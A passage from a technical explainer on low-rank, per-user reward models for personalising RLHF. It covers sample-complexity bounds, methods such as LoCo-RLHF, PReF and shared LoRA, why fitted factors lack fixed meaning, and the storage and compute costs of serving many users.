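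These numbers also don't account for the accuracy we want. At 5.5 comparisons per user, the expression under the square root equals 1. An excess loss of 1 would be useless, since a model that gives every response a 50 per cent chance has a total loss of only 0.69. Reducing the square root to 0.1 takes 100 times as many comparisons, or 550 per user before logarithms. The figure of 5.5 shows how the requirement scales with the size of the problem, but five or six answers per user probably won't be enough to fit the factors.

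Lu and Negahban (2014), in *Individualized Rank Aggregation using Nuclear Norm Regularization*, had independently analysed a similar method, which adds the nuclear norm to the loss as a penalty. Their theorem concerns the error in the rewards themselves. They scale the reward matrix so that its squared entries sum to at most 1, and take d to be the average of d₁ and d₂. If the matrix has rank K, the square root of the summed squared errors is, with high probability, at most a constant times

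√(K d log d / n).

In the example with 10,000 users, K d log d is about 237,000, or 24 comparisons per user. We can't conclude that this method needs fewer comparisons than Park and colleagues' method, because the constants in the two theorems are unknown and the theorems measure different errors.

Lu and Negahban checked the scaling in simulations with equal numbers of users and items (100, 150, 200 or 250 of each) and a true rank of four. Larger tables needed more comparisons to reach the same error, but the four curves of squared error against n/(K d log d) nearly coincided, as the theorem predicts.

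### When nobody sees the same text twice

Both results assume that d₂ stays fixed while comparisons accumulate. This is reasonable for films but not for chatbot responses. Suppose 10,000 users each make 50 comparisons, each between two new responses to the user's own prompt. The reward matrix then has a million columns. With five factors it has 5.05 million unknown numbers, or 505 per user, and there are only 50 comparisons per user to estimate them.

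If we treated each response as a separate item, no amount of data of this kind would be enough. Every comparison would bring in two new responses, each with five unknown factor scores, so we would gain one binary answer and ten unknowns.

The remedy is to calculate the factor scores from features of the text. If a frozen network supplies an embedding of D numbers and each factor is a weighted sum of them, the factors have K × D unknown weights however many responses people write. D therefore replaces d₂ in the count, and the total becomes K(d₁ + D). With 10,000 users, five factors and an embedding of 4,096 numbers, this is 70,480, or about seven per user.

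With a fixed list, a model can learn that some users love a film for a reason nobody has recorded. A model that relies on an embedding can learn this only if the embedding reflects that reason.

### LoCo-RLHF

Lee and colleagues describe the users by features too in LoCo-RLHF (low-rank contextual RLHF). Their reward, r = xᵀΘφ, combines d_x user features with d_φ response features through a matrix Θ of rank K, so the number of unknowns no longer depends on the number of users or responses.

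After estimating the rewards, the method also has to choose responses for users who may differ from the people who supplied the comparisons. In Lee and colleagues' example, college students supply the comparisons and preschool children use the model. The method can produce a policy that adapts to each user's features or, if those features will be unavailable in use, a single policy that maximises the average reward over the expected mix of users.

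LoCo-RLHF first fits Θ to part of the data by maximising the Bradley-Terry likelihood over matrices of rank K. To do this, it writes Θ = UVᵀ and alternates gradient steps on U and V. The singular value decomposition of the fitted matrix gives K directions in the space of user features and K in the space of response features. These estimate the directions that affect the reward.

The method then rotates both sets of features so that the estimated directions come first, which divides Θ into four blocks. For 200 user features, 4,096 response features and rank five, the blocks have the following sizes.

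| | 5 estimated response directions | 4,091 other response directions |
|---|---|---|
| 5 estimated user directions | 25 entries | 20,455 entries |
| 195 other user directions | 975 entries | 797,745 entries |

If the estimated directions were perfect, only the block of 25 entries would be non-zero. Errors in the user directions put small values in the block of 975, and errors in the response directions put small values in the block of 20,455. The largest block is non-zero only when both sets of directions are wrong, and its values depend on the product of the two errors. If each error is about 10 per cent, their product is about 1 per cent. LoCo-RLHF sets this block to zero and keeps the other K(d_x + d_φ) − K² = 21,455 entries.

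It re-estimates these entries from the rest of the data by ordinary logistic regression. This lets Lee and colleagues calculate a confidence set, the parameter values that fit the comparisons nearly as well as the best estimate θ̂.

To choose a response, the method uses the lowest expected reward that the confidence set allows. In the experiments, this amounts to scoring each response by

θ̂ · z − C‖z‖,

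where z holds the rotated products of the user's features and the response's features, without those that belong to the discarded block. The length ‖z‖ is greater in directions that few comparisons covered, and C sets the strength of the penalty. For example, a response with an estimated reward of 1.0 and a penalty of 0.6 scores 0.4. It loses to a response with an estimated reward of 0.8 and a penalty of 0.1, which scores 0.7. Researchers call this approach pessimism. It protects the policy from responses that look good only because the data say little about them.

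### How much LoCo-RLHF saves

Lee and colleagues measure performance by the suboptimality gap, which is the expected reward that a policy loses compared with the best possible policy. For n comparisons, their bound is of order

C* √(K(d_x + d_φ)/n),

where C* is smaller when the comparisons cover the responses that the best policy would choose. For a pessimistic method without the rank assumption, they take a bound from work by Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023). It has d_x d_φ in place of K(d_x + d_φ):

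C* √(d_x d_φ/n).

The size of the improvement depends mainly on how many features describe each user. The table assumes rank five and 4,096 response features.

| User features | Entries in Θ | Parameters at rank five | Saving in parameters | Reduction in the bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40,960 | 20,505 | 2-fold | 1.4-fold |
| 50 | 204,800 | 20,705 | 10-fold | 3.1-fold |
| 200 | 819,200 | 21,455 | 38-fold | 6.2-fold |
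| 1,000 | 4,096,000 | 25,455 | 161-fold | 12.7-fold |

When the response features greatly outnumber the user features, the rank assumption reduces the number of parameters by a factor of about d_x/K. If each user has only ten features, Θ has ten rows and its rank cannot exceed ten, so assuming a rank of five removes only about half of the unknowns. The assumption saves a great deal when each user has many features, for example from a detailed survey.

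The proof requires a minimum number of comparisons that the bound doesn't show. In the detailed version of the theorem about the initial fit, the error bound is inversely proportional to the smallest eigenvalue of a matrix with d_x d_φ rows, which averages one term for each comparison. If there are fewer comparisons than rows, this eigenvalue is zero and the bound is infinite. With 200 user features, the theorem guarantees nothing until the initial fit has at least 819,200 comparisons.

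The theorem also requires a starting estimate close to the true Θ. Lee and colleagues suggest fitting Θ without the rank constraint, which works when data are plentiful. But then we need enough data to estimate the full matrix before the rank assumption can help. Their proof supports the claim that the assumption reduces the error in a large dataset, but it does not establish that we could manage with fewer comparisons than Θ has entries.

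Lu and Negahban avoid this problem by requiring only that the comparisons reveal errors whose nuclear norm is small relative to their overall size. A dataset can meet this requirement even when it is too small to reveal every possible error. Their theorem also doesn't require a starting estimate, because every local minimum of their loss is a global minimum.

### Simulations and PersonalLLM

Lee and colleagues tested LoCo-RLHF in simulations with 20 user features, ten possible actions and 29 features for each combination of situation and action. They generated between 1,000 and 10,000 comparisons and repeated each simulation 20 times. Even the smallest dataset had more comparisons than the 580 unknown entries in Θ, so the simulations don't show whether the method works with fewer comparisons than unknowns.

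They compared LoCo-RLHF with two policies that estimate all 580 entries. One picks the action with the highest estimated reward, and the other applies a pessimistic penalty. When the true rank was three, LoCo-RLHF had the smallest suboptimality gap in every setting and the policy without pessimism had the largest. All three did worse when more of the comparisons involved the same two actions, but LoCo-RLHF's advantage grew.

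They also varied the true rank. With rank one, LoCo-RLHF's gap was almost zero. Its lead over the other policies was smaller at ranks three and five, which fits the parameter count. The full matrix has 580 entries, but a rank-one model has to estimate only 48 parameters, a rank-three model 138 and a rank-five model 220.

The bound relies on separate data for finding the directions and for estimating the remaining entries. In practice, LoCo-RLHF did best when it used the whole dataset for both steps, so Lee and colleagues did this in their other experiments. To set the strength of the penalty, they tried multipliers of 1, 5 and 10, and chose 5 because 1 gave little protection and 10 made the policy too cautious.

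Their other test used PersonalLLM, a benchmark with 9,402 training prompts and 1,000 test prompts. Each prompt has eight responses from different language models, and ten reward models have scored every response. Lee and colleagues standardised each of the ten scores to mean 0 and variance 1 and used them as the response features. LoCo-RLHF again had a smaller gap than both alternatives at every rank they tried. When they added features made of random noise, LoCo-RLHF's performance remained stable while the other policies got worse.

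This test uses real prompts and responses with simulated users. Lee and colleagues drew the user features from a uniform distribution, constructed a low-rank Θ and generated the choices from the Bradley-Terry model. The results show that the method can exploit low-rank structure among realistic responses when the structure is built in, but not that real users have it.

### Shared factors without user features

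Park and colleagues (the group that proposed clustering in 2024, not the *Preference Completion* group) use no user features and learn each user's K weights from that user's choices. The shared factors are functions of an embedding of D numbers.

Suppose that d₁ users make m comparisons each and that the factors are linear in the embedding. Apart from logarithms and constants, the bound on each user's suboptimality gap is

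√(K²(D + d₁)/(d₁m) + K/m).

The K²(D + d₁) term comes from learning the shared factors, and the K/m term comes from learning the user's own weights. With 10,000 users, an embedding of 4,096 numbers and five factors, the two terms are about 35/m and 5/m. The model has 70,480 parameters, compared with almost 41 million if every user had a separate weight for each number in the embedding.

Park and colleagues also prove that no method can guarantee a gap smaller than a constant times √(K/m). For linear factors, their own bound is larger by a factor of about √K, and they leave open whether a better analysis could remove this difference. Their bound for a new user, whose choices were not used to fit the factors, has almost the same form.

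The guarantee needs four assumptions beyond bounded rewards and weights:

- The true rewards have the assumed form, with K shared factors.
- The users are diverse, which means that their weights are spread fairly evenly over all K dimensions. Formally, the square of the Kth singular value of the table of user weights must be at least of order d₁/K.
- Only one set of factors, apart from rotations, can produce the users' rewards.
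- There are enough comparisons for averages in the sample to be within 10 per cent of their true values, for every candidate set of factors. Linear factors need roughly D comparisons for this.

Park and colleagues also bound the error of their clustering method. More clusters reduce the error from treating different people alike but leave less data for each cluster. The part of the bound that depends on the amount of data shrinks with the fourth root of m, the number of comparisons per user, so halving it takes 16 times as many comparisons, compared with four times as many for the individual model.

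### A shared LoRA

A developer may want to adapt the network itself to each user, not only the weights on its final outputs. *A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) does this with LoRA. Each user's reward model has a p × q parameter matrix, which equals the original matrix plus an update BW_u. The matrix B has k columns and is shared by all users, while W_u has k rows and is specific to user u. Placed side by side, all the users' updates form a matrix of rank at most k.

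For 10,000 users, parameter matrices of 4,096 × 4,096 and k = 8, the number of parameters per user is as follows.

| Method | Formula | Parameters per user |
|---|---|---|
| Separate full matrices | pq | 16,777,216 |
| Separate LoRA for each user | k(p + q) | 65,536 |
| LoRA with a shared B | k(p/d₁ + q) | 32,771 |

Most of the saving comes from using LoRA rather than from sharing B. When the matrices are square, sharing B at most halves the number of parameters per user, because each user still has a private W_u with 32,768 entries. The gain is smaller with few users. If five people shared B, there would be about 39,300 parameters per user.

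Liu and colleagues describe their data requirement as similar to Park and colleagues' requirement for shared factors. The formulas look alike, but Park and colleagues' model sets q = 1, so each user has k private numbers. When q is 4,096, the private part of the requirement is 4,096 times as large.

A shared LoRA does not make the reward matrix low-rank in the usual sense either. Even if rewards were linear in the parameters, each user would have kq = 32,768 weights, so the rank could be as high as that or the number of users, whichever is smaller.

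Liu and colleagues' guarantee requires more data but covers more kinds of reward function. Rewards must change smoothly with the parameters, the parameters must be bounded, and differences between reward functions in the sample must be close to their true values. The users' true updates need not share k directions exactly, but if they don't, the bound has an additional term that depends on the singular values after the kth.

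This term shrinks slowly because its contribution to the average suboptimality gap is proportional to (T/d₁)^(1/4), where T is the sum of the squares of those remaining singular values. Reducing T/d₁ from 0.01 to 0.0001 only lowers the fourth root from about 0.32 to 0.1. More comparisons per user don't reduce this term. The bound for an individual user also includes that user's distance from the shared directions, so someone with unusual preferences can get a poor model even if the average gap is small.

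### What happens when the assumptions fail

All these savings depend on the rank. If we allow ten factors when five would do, the number of parameters roughly doubles, and so does the number of comparisons we need. If we allow too few and keep the rank fixed, the model has an error that more data cannot remove.

Lee and colleagues choose the rank by adding a penalty to the average loss for each extra parameter. In a simulation with a true rank of three, this method reliably found the correct rank once there were enough comparisons. A fourth factor adds 42 parameters, so with 10,000 comparisons the method includes it only if it reduces the average loss by more than about 0.004. The method might therefore leave out a real factor that matters to few people.

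Real preferences may have a few strong factors and many weak ones. Lu and Negahban's theorem allows for this by adding a term to its bound for the components beyond the first K. Suppose a matrix has one singular value of 0.87 and 100 singular values of 0.05, and there are enough comparisons that the bound would be 0.01 if the matrix had rank one. The largest component accounts for 75 per cent of the sum of the squared singular values, but if we set K = 1, the weak components raise the bound from 0.01 to 0.22. Setting K = 101 gives a bound of 0.10, and reducing that to 0.01 would take about 100 times as many comparisons.

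Bounded rewards matter because it is hard to estimate the size of a reward gap from near-certain choices. A person who chooses one response 99 per cent of the time and a person who chooses it 99.9 per cent of the time will usually give identical answers. Lu and Negahban's error bound contains the factor 1/(p(1 − p)), where p is the probability of the preferred choice at the largest possible gap. If rewards run from −1 to 1, p is 0.88 and the factor is 9.5. If they run from −3 to 3, p is 0.998 and the factor is 405. The number of comparisons needed for the same error bound grows with the square of this factor, so the wider range requires about 1,800 times as many.

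Part of this increase may come from the method of proof. Oh and colleagues' error bound for rankings of several items grows like e^(6α), where α is the largest difference between one user's rewards. The error in their simulations grew at most linearly with α, and they regard the exponential as a weakness of the analysis. Predicting choices is also easier than recovering rewards. In Park and colleagues' 2015 bound, tripling the largest reward multiplies the number of comparisons by only nine.

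The limit on rewards also rules out preferences concentrated in a few cells of the table. Lu and Negahban give the example of a matrix that is zero everywhere except for a 1 and a −1 in the same row. It has rank one, but a random sample of comparisons would almost certainly miss both cells, so we would have to observe nearly the whole matrix to find them.

The **smallest non-zero singular value** measures the strength of the weakest factor. If it is tiny, that factor's direction is hard to estimate from the comparisons. In LoCo-RLHF, the bound on the discarded block is inversely proportional to the cube of this value, so making the weakest factor ten times weaker makes the bound 1,000 times larger. The error shrinks as data accumulate, but it can dominate in a dataset of moderate size.

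Suppose that only 100 of 10,000 users care about the fifth factor, each with a weight of 1, and that their other weights are unrelated to it. The square of the fifth singular value is then about 100, but Park and colleagues' diversity condition requires it to be on the order of 10,000/5 = 2,000. Liu and colleagues divide part of their bound by this squared singular value per user. Here that is 0.01, which makes that part 100 times larger than if it were 1.

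Liu and colleagues describe a large value of this quantity as a sign of low diversity, whereas Park and colleagues call it diversity. But when each user has a single column of weights, both groups ask that users differ from one another in all K shared directions and hardly at all in any others.

A weak factor does much less harm to average predictions. Park and colleagues' 2015 bound does not depend on the smallest singular value, because missing a factor that matters to 1 per cent of users barely changes the average loss. Those 100 users would still get poor predictions.

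The theorems also depend on which comparisons people make. Lu and Negahban assume random sampling, as do Oh and colleagues. Park and colleagues' 2015 theorem allows uneven sampling but gives a weaker bound. Their bound is proportional to a factor κ, which is at least as large as the ratio between how often a user compares the most common item and how often they would compare it if all items were equally common. If each user only judges items from their own 1 per cent of the list, κ is at least 100, and keeping the bound the same would take at least 10,000 times as many comparisons. Chatbot users who only judge responses to their own prompts are in a similar position.

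For LoCo-RLHF, uneven data increase C*. In the simulations that varied the rank, two-thirds of the comparisons were between the same two actions, and each of the other eight actions appeared in about 37 of every 1,000 comparisons. This was enough to estimate their rewards, though less accurately. If no comparison had varied some feature of the responses, the data would contain no information about how much anyone values it. The pessimistic penalty would then keep the policy away from responses that depend on that feature. If the best response were one of them, C* would be infinite and the bound would provide no guarantee, whatever the rank.

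## How are the factors and weights learned, and what does it cost?

To fit a low-rank reward model, we have to estimate the factors and the user weights from the same comparisons. Suppose that in comparison n, user u chose y⁺ over y⁻ in answer to the prompt x. Let d_n = φ(x, y⁺) − φ(x, y⁻) be the K differences between the two responses' factor scores. The Bradley-Terry model gives this choice a probability of σ(w_u · d_n), so the most likely factors and weights are the ones that minimise the loss

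L = −Σ_n ln σ(w_u · d_n),

where the sum covers every comparison by every user.

Shenfeld et al. and Eldagla et al. count all comparisons equally, so a user who made 200 comparisons influences the factors 40 times as much as a user who made five. Bose et al. average the loss within each user first, which gives every user the same influence, but each noisy answer from the user with five comparisons then counts 40 times as much as an answer from the user with 200.

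### Why the loss is not convex

If the factors are fixed, finding one user's weights is a logistic regression with K inputs. The loss is convex, so any local minimum is also a global minimum. If the weights are fixed and each factor is a weighted sum of the embedding's D numbers, finding the factors is also a logistic regression, with K × D unknowns.

The difficulty comes from estimating the factors and weights together, because the loss depends on their product. For one user, one factor and one comparison, the loss is ln(1 + e^(−wd)). It is 0.018 both at w = 2, d = 2 and at w = −2, d = −2, but 0.693 at the midpoint, w = 0, d = 0. The loss is therefore not convex in w and d together, since a convex function cannot be higher at the midpoint than at both ends.

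The slope at the midpoint is zero in both w and d, so a fit that starts with every number at zero never moves.

Having two solutions is harmless in this example, because reversing both signs gives the same reward. Larger problems can also have local minima with different rewards. Shenfeld and colleagues report that the fit is sensitive to its starting values and can end with user weights that carry no information about the users.

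### The convex route

We can avoid the product of factors by optimizing the reward matrix directly. The loss is convex in the matrix's entries, but a limit on the rank is not a convex constraint, since the average of two rank-one matrices can have rank two. The usual substitute is a penalty on the nuclear norm.

Proximal gradient descent handles this penalty by repeating two steps. It first adjusts the matrix entries to reduce the loss. It then computes the singular values, subtracts a constant τ from each, sets any negative results to zero and rebuilds the matrix. With τ = 1, singular values of 5, 3, 0.8 and 0.4 become 4, 2, 0 and 0, so the rank falls from four to two.

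Gunasekar, Koyejo and Ghosh (2016), in *Preference Completion from Partial Rankings*, use this algorithm without the Bradley-Terry model. They assume only that the order of a user's recorded scores is reliable, because a rating scale can distort the sizes of the scores and raise the rank of the table. Their method keeps a second table of target scores, which can be any values that preserve each user's recorded order with a minimum gap. In each round, the observed rewards move halfway towards the targets, and the algorithm reduces the singular values. The targets move halfway towards the previous rewards, then shift to the nearest allowed values. When each user has ranked their items completely, the method needs at most a logarithmic factor more computation than standard convex matrix completion.

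This method doesn't depend on a good starting point, but it takes a lot of computation for text. The matrix would need a row for each user and a column for each number in the embedding, so a million users and 4,096 columns would give 4.1 billion entries. Every round would require computing at least the matrix's largest singular values. The penalty also shrinks the strong components along with the weak ones, which makes users' preferences look weaker than they are.

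### Alternating steps and PReF

Most methods for language models fit the factors and weights directly. An alternating method improves each user's weights with the factors fixed, then uses everyone's comparisons to improve the factors with the weights fixed, and repeats. If it solves each step exactly, the loss never rises, but the method can stop at a poor local minimum. Eldagla and colleagues instead update the factors and weights together by gradient descent.

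The scale of the starting values also affects training. If random starting values give a correctly ranked pair a reward gap of 10, the slope of the loss with respect to that gap is σ(−10), about 0.00005, so the pair has almost no effect on training. Eldagla and colleagues avoid this by scaling the initial factors so that the reward gaps have a standard deviation of 1.

PReF (Personalization via Reward Factorization), which is Shenfeld and colleagues' method, calculates its starting values from the data:

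1. Build a table A with a row for each user and a column for each pair of responses. An entry is 1 if the user preferred the first response and 0 if they preferred the second.
2. Compute the K largest components of its singular value decomposition, A ≈ UΣVᵀ.
3. Use UΣ^(1/2) as the starting user weights and Σ^(1/2)Vᵀ as the starting factor differences for each pair.
4. Train a neural network to reproduce these factor differences from the text.
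5. Adjust the network and the user weights together to minimise the Bradley-Terry loss plus a penalty on the squared user weights.

The decomposition needs many users to have judged the same pairs. It also codes choices as zeros and ones, which makes the starting values depend on the arbitrary order in which a pair's two responses are listed. Reversing the order should only change the sign of the factor differences, but it turns the column (1, 0, 1) into (0, 1, 0), which is not its negative. Subtracting a half from every entry would prevent this, although the published algorithm doesn't do so. The loss in the last step does not depend on the order.

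To test these choices, Shenfeld and colleagues trained ten models on the same data with different random seeds. Replacing the decomposition with random starting values made performance vary much more between runs, particularly for new users. Removing the penalty also increased the variation. This suggests that both choices make training more reliable, but the users were simulated, so the test doesn't show that the method finds the right factors for real people.

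The penalty is meant to stop the weights or the factor scores from becoming very large. But it cannot determine their scale on its own, because dividing all the weights by 10 and multiplying all the factor scores by 10 leaves the rewards unchanged and makes the penalty 100 times smaller. PReF trains for only 500 or 1,000 steps, which limits how far the scores can grow.

Penalising the squares of both the weights and the factor scores would fix their scale. For example, if a weight times a factor score must equal 4, the sum of their squares is smallest when both are 2. In general, for a fixed product of the weight and score matrices, the smallest possible value of half the sum of their squared entries is the nuclear norm of that product. Gradient descent with both penalties therefore optimises the same objective as the convex method if K is large enough.

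When tuning their method, Eldagla and colleagues also found that changing only the random starting values moved validation accuracy by about 0.03, whereas neighbouring settings differed by about 0.001. They used the same starting values for every setting so that they wouldn't choose a setting because of a lucky start.

Some of this variation can come from stopping too early. In a later experiment, Eldagla and colleagues compared the shared directions learned from ten random starts. The average cosine similarity between runs was 0.82 after 1,500 steps, which looked like several distinct solutions, but it rose to 0.9999 after 10,000 steps. But this was a relatively easy case because the personal deviations in their fits were small. Without deviations, the problem reduces to a single logistic regression, which is convex.

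### What computes the factor scores

Bose and colleagues list three ways to turn text into factor scores. The simplest is a linear map, φ(x, y) = A e(x, y), where e is a frozen embedding and A has K rows and D columns. With six factors and a 4,096-dimensional embedding, A has 24,576 entries. A linear map can only score features that the embedding already encodes as directions.

A small neural network can replace A and respond to combinations of the embedding's numbers. With one hidden layer of 512 units and six outputs, it would have about 2.1 million parameters. The last and most flexible of the three options is to adapt earlier layers of the language model with LoRA. This lets the embedding change, so we can no longer compute the embeddings once and reuse them.

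Reusing embeddings greatly reduces the computation needed. Eldagla and colleagues computed about 113,000 embeddings with an eight-billion-parameter reward model, using less than $15 of GPU time. Fitting eight factors to 200 users then took about three minutes on an ordinary processor, and all 301 recorded fits took about 15 hours.

Liu and colleagues use LoRA differently, with one thin matrix shared by all users and the other private to each. They adapt only the query and key matrices, which determine how a language model's attention layers relate words to each other, and set the LoRA rank to 32. Training on 26,865 comparisons from five annotators took about six hours on one A100 GPU.

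Three starting points were tested. The standard one sets the shared matrix to zero and fills the private matrices with random numbers. Their product is zero, so every user begins with the original model, but training can still proceed because only one of the two matrices is zero. The other two come from first training a single LoRA on everyone's comparisons, either for two of the three passes through the data or for 0.3 of a pass. The longer period worked best with GPT-J 6B and the shorter one with Llama-3 8B.

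The choice of which matrix to share also has to be tested. A LoRA update uses one matrix to compress a layer's input to a few numbers and another to expand those numbers to the size of the layer's output. Earlier researchers shared the compressing matrix because they had found that it was more similar across tasks. Liu and colleagues got better accuracy by sharing the expanding matrix, for all five annotators and both language models.

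However the factors are learned, they will pick up any consistent difference between preferred and rejected texts. Eldagla and colleagues found that the code released with LoRe (Bose and colleagues) stored preferred responses as plain text but rejected responses as lists, with brackets and quotation marks. The factors all converged on one direction that detected this formatting, but they no longer did so when both kinds of response had the same format. Nearly identical factors can therefore indicate faulty data preparation rather than agreement among users.

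### Why factors have no fixed meaning

Suppose that we have found factors φ and weights w that fit the data. Choose any invertible K × K matrix R, replace φ with Rφ, and replace w with R⁻ᵀw, where R⁻ᵀ is the transpose of R's inverse. Every reward stays the same:

(R⁻ᵀw) · (Rφ) = wᵀR⁻¹Rφ = w · φ.

For Ana, Ben and Cleo, we can replace detail and warmth with two other factors, detail plus warmth and detail minus warmth.

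| User | Weights on detail and warmth | Weights on their sum and difference |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | (1, 0) | (½, ½) |
| Ben | (0, 1) | (½, −½) |
| Cleo | (1, −1) | (0, 1) |

The response y₄ scored −1 on detail and 1 on warmth, so it scores 0 on the sum and −2 on the difference. The rewards are still −1 for Ana, 1 for Ben and −2 for Cleo. In the first description Ana cares about one thing and Cleo about two, while in the second Ana cares about two and Cleo about one. We cannot determine from comparisons which description is right, because both predict the same choices.

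The choice of R changes the individual factors and weights, but not the users' reward functions or the set of reward functions that we can build from the factors. It therefore also affects attempts to group users by their weights. If we multiply the warmth scores by 10 and divide the warmth weights by 10, Cleo's weights become (1, −0.1). Her weights are now almost identical to Ana's, although neither woman's rewards have changed.

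A name such as "formality" or "brevity" therefore describes one choice of axes. Eldagla and colleagues point out that a suitable R can give a fitted factor any cosine similarity with a concept's direction. They instead interpret the shared direction and each user's full direction, which don't change with R. When they need separate axes, they propose finding the principal components of the users' deviations from the shared direction, then applying a varimax rotation to look for axes on which a few values are large and the rest are close to zero. This gives reproducible axes for a given set of deviations, but another convention could give different ones.

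Shenfeld and colleagues tried to name what PReF had learned from 84 simulated users. Each user was a language model told to prefer two traits, such as formal and concise writing, drawn from seven pairs of opposites. The researchers computed the principal components of the responses' factor scores and showed GPT-4 the responses that scored highest and lowest on each component. GPT-4 suggested labels for the differences, including "Informal vs. Formal" and "Conciseness vs. Elaborateness", which resemble traits the researchers had given the simulated users.

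The exercise shows that the factor scores retained some of the planted differences. It doesn't show that PReF had a formality factor, because the labels describe principal components of the scores rather than the factors themselves. Rotating the factors leaves these components unchanged, but stretching one factor can change them. The components also depend on how the responses vary, and the researchers had generated the responses from the same traits as the users. With real users, GPT-4 would return a phrase for every component, whether or not anyone's choices depended on it. A better check would be to write new pairs of responses that differ only in the named trait and see whether the component ranks them as the label predicts.

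### Simplex or signed weights

Restricting the weights removes some of this freedom. Under simplex weights, R must keep every user's weights nonnegative and summing to one. But several sets of factors can still satisfy these conditions. Suppose two users have weights (0.7, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.7). We can use their reward functions as the factors instead, and their weights become (1, 0) and (0, 1). The simplex constraint determines the factors only if enough users are known to lie on its edges or at its corners.

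The restriction also limits which disagreements the model can represent. With one factor, the only simplex weight is 1, so all users have exactly the same reward function. Two factors v and −v with non-negative weights a and b give the reward

av + b(−v) = (a − b)v,

which covers every positive and negative multiple of v, just as one signed weight does. If the weights must also sum to one, a − b stays between −1 and 1. The factors then have to be large enough for the most decided user, and a user who cares little about v gets nearly equal weights on both.

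Users who can be represented with K signed factors never need more than K + 1 factors with simplex weights. Ana, Ben and Cleo need two signed factors, or three with simplex weights, which could be their own reward functions. Two factors with simplex weights would place every user on a line between two reward functions, and these three users' reward functions don't lie on one line.

A simplex model with K factors is thus a fixed reward plus at most K − 1 ways for users to differ. We can see this by writing the weight on the last factor as one minus the others:

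r_u = φ_K + w_u1(φ_1 − φ_K) + … + w_u(K−1)(φ_(K−1) − φ_K).

When comparing simplex and signed models with the same K, we should remember that the simplex model has one dimension fewer for disagreement.

With signed weights, if a single-factor model mistakenly gives a user a slightly negative weight, it reverses all of that user's predicted choices. In Eldagla and colleagues' fits to real users, the weight was negative in 13 of 1,000 cases, too few to have much effect on average accuracy.

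### A shared part and a personal part

Eldagla and colleagues call their method Reward Basis Decomposition. It keeps signed weights and splits them as w_u = w̄ + δ_u, with a separate penalty for each part. With linear factors, the shared direction in the embedding is Aᵀw̄ and user u's deviation from it is Aᵀδ_u. The method adds the following penalty to the average loss:

λ_pop ‖Aᵀw̄‖² + (λ_δ/N) Σ_u ‖Aᵀδ_u‖²,

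where N is the number of users.

The comparisons alone cannot determine the split between w̄ and the δ_u, because adding the same vector to w̄ and subtracting it from every δ_u leaves everyone's reward unchanged. The penalties determine it. At the minimum, the average deviation equals λ_pop/λ_δ times the shared direction. Eldagla and colleagues chose λ_pop = 0.01 and λ_δ = 10 after trying 33 combinations of penalties and learning rates, so the average deviation should be only a thousandth of the shared direction, and the shared direction should be almost exactly the average of the users' reward directions.

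A large λ_δ pulls every user's reward function towards the shared one, and in the limit everyone has the same reward model. The penalty is equally strong for every user, so users who made few comparisons stay closer to the shared function than users who made many. This is sensible because a few answers are weak evidence that someone's preferences are unusual.

PReF penalises the weights, so rescaling the factors changes its penalty. Eldagla and colleagues instead penalise the reward directions, which are the same for every choice of R. With their split into shared and personal parts, setting every δ_u to zero gives the predictions of the shared part alone, and any loss of accuracy measures how much the personal parts contributed.

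### The cost for a million users

Suppose a service has a million users, an embedding of 4,096 numbers and six factors. It stores six numbers for each user. The table compares this with giving each user more parameters of their own, at four bytes per number. The LoRA row assumes Liu and colleagues' settings for Llama-3 8B, which has 32 layers.

| Private parameters | Numbers per user | Storage for a million users |
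|---|---|---|
| Six user weights | 6 | 24 MB |
| A separate linear head | 4,096 | 16.4 GB |
| The private half of a shared LoRA | 8,388,608 | 33.6 TB |
| A separate model with 8 billion parameters | 8 billion | 32,000 TB |

Besides the user weights, the low-rank model needs the 24,576 entries of A and one copy of the network that computes the embeddings. Training it from scratch on all million users means fitting

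6 × (4,096 + 1,000,000) = 6,024,576 numbers,

of which 99.6 per cent are user weights. A new user adds six, and since the factors are already fixed, finding them is a small convex problem.

Bose and colleagues state that LoRe's trainable parameter count grows more efficiently with the number of users than those of two other methods, but their own formulas don't support this. PAL, which describes each user as a mixture of K prototypes, adds K parameters for each new user, as LoRe does, so it stays 2.36 million parameters larger than LoRe as users are added. Variational preference learning (VPL) uses a network to turn a user's past choices into a vector that describes the user, and it has about 2.36 million trainable parameters however many users there are. With six factors, LoRe has fewer parameters than VPL up to about 389,000 users and more beyond that. LoRe still needs much less storage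 for each user, because VPL's user vectors have 512 numbers.

Shared factors reduce scoring time less than they reduce storage. A network with eight billion parameters needs roughly 8 trillion operations to read a prompt and response of 500 tokens. Calculating six factor scores then takes 24,576 multiplications, and each user's reward takes six more. Computing one response's reward for all million users would take 6 million multiplications with the weights and 4.1 billion with separate linear heads. Both are tiny compared with running the network once. Private LoRAs would need far more computation, because the network would have to run again for every user.

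### Serving many users with a few models

A reward model only scores responses. To write responses for a particular user, a developer could train a language model on that user's reward function, but a million users would require a million training runs. The weighted-sum form allows several methods that require less computation.

Bose and colleagues propose training one language model for each factor and combining them when a user asks a question. The standard objective in RLHF rewards good responses and penalises departures from an original model π₀. If β sets the strength of that penalty, the best model for user u gives a response the probability

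π_u(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) exp(r_u(x, y)/β).

Let π_k be the model trained in the same way for factor k alone. Because r_u is a weighted sum of the factors, we can write the user's model in terms of these K models:

π_u ∝ π₀ × (π_1/π₀)^(w_u1) × … × (π_K/π₀)^(w_uK).

With simplex weights, π₀ cancels and the result is a weighted geometric average. For example, if one model gives the first of two possible responses a probability of 0.8 and another gives it 0.3, a user with equal weights gets a probability of 0.57. The formula also works with signed weights, because a negative weight moves the result away from what that factor's model favours.

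The formula is exact for whole responses, but language models write one token at a time. Applying it to each token is an approximation because it ignores how a token affects the quality of what can follow. It also requires running all K models for every token. Averaging the models' parameters with the user's weights and running only the merged model is faster per token, but a network's output is not linear in its parameters, so the merged model may not be the best for the user. The service also has to prepare a different merged model for each set of weights.

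Bose and colleagues show that a developer can skip the reward model. They replace each factor score with β ln(π_k/π₀) and fit the K language models and the user weights directly to the comparisons. Adding a user still requires only K weights, but the developer must now train K language models instead of a small map on frozen embeddings.

Shenfeld and colleagues guide a single language model as it generates text, without changing its parameters. In some experiments they use value-augmented sampling, which estimates the reward each possible next token is likely to lead to and makes tokens with higher estimates more probable.

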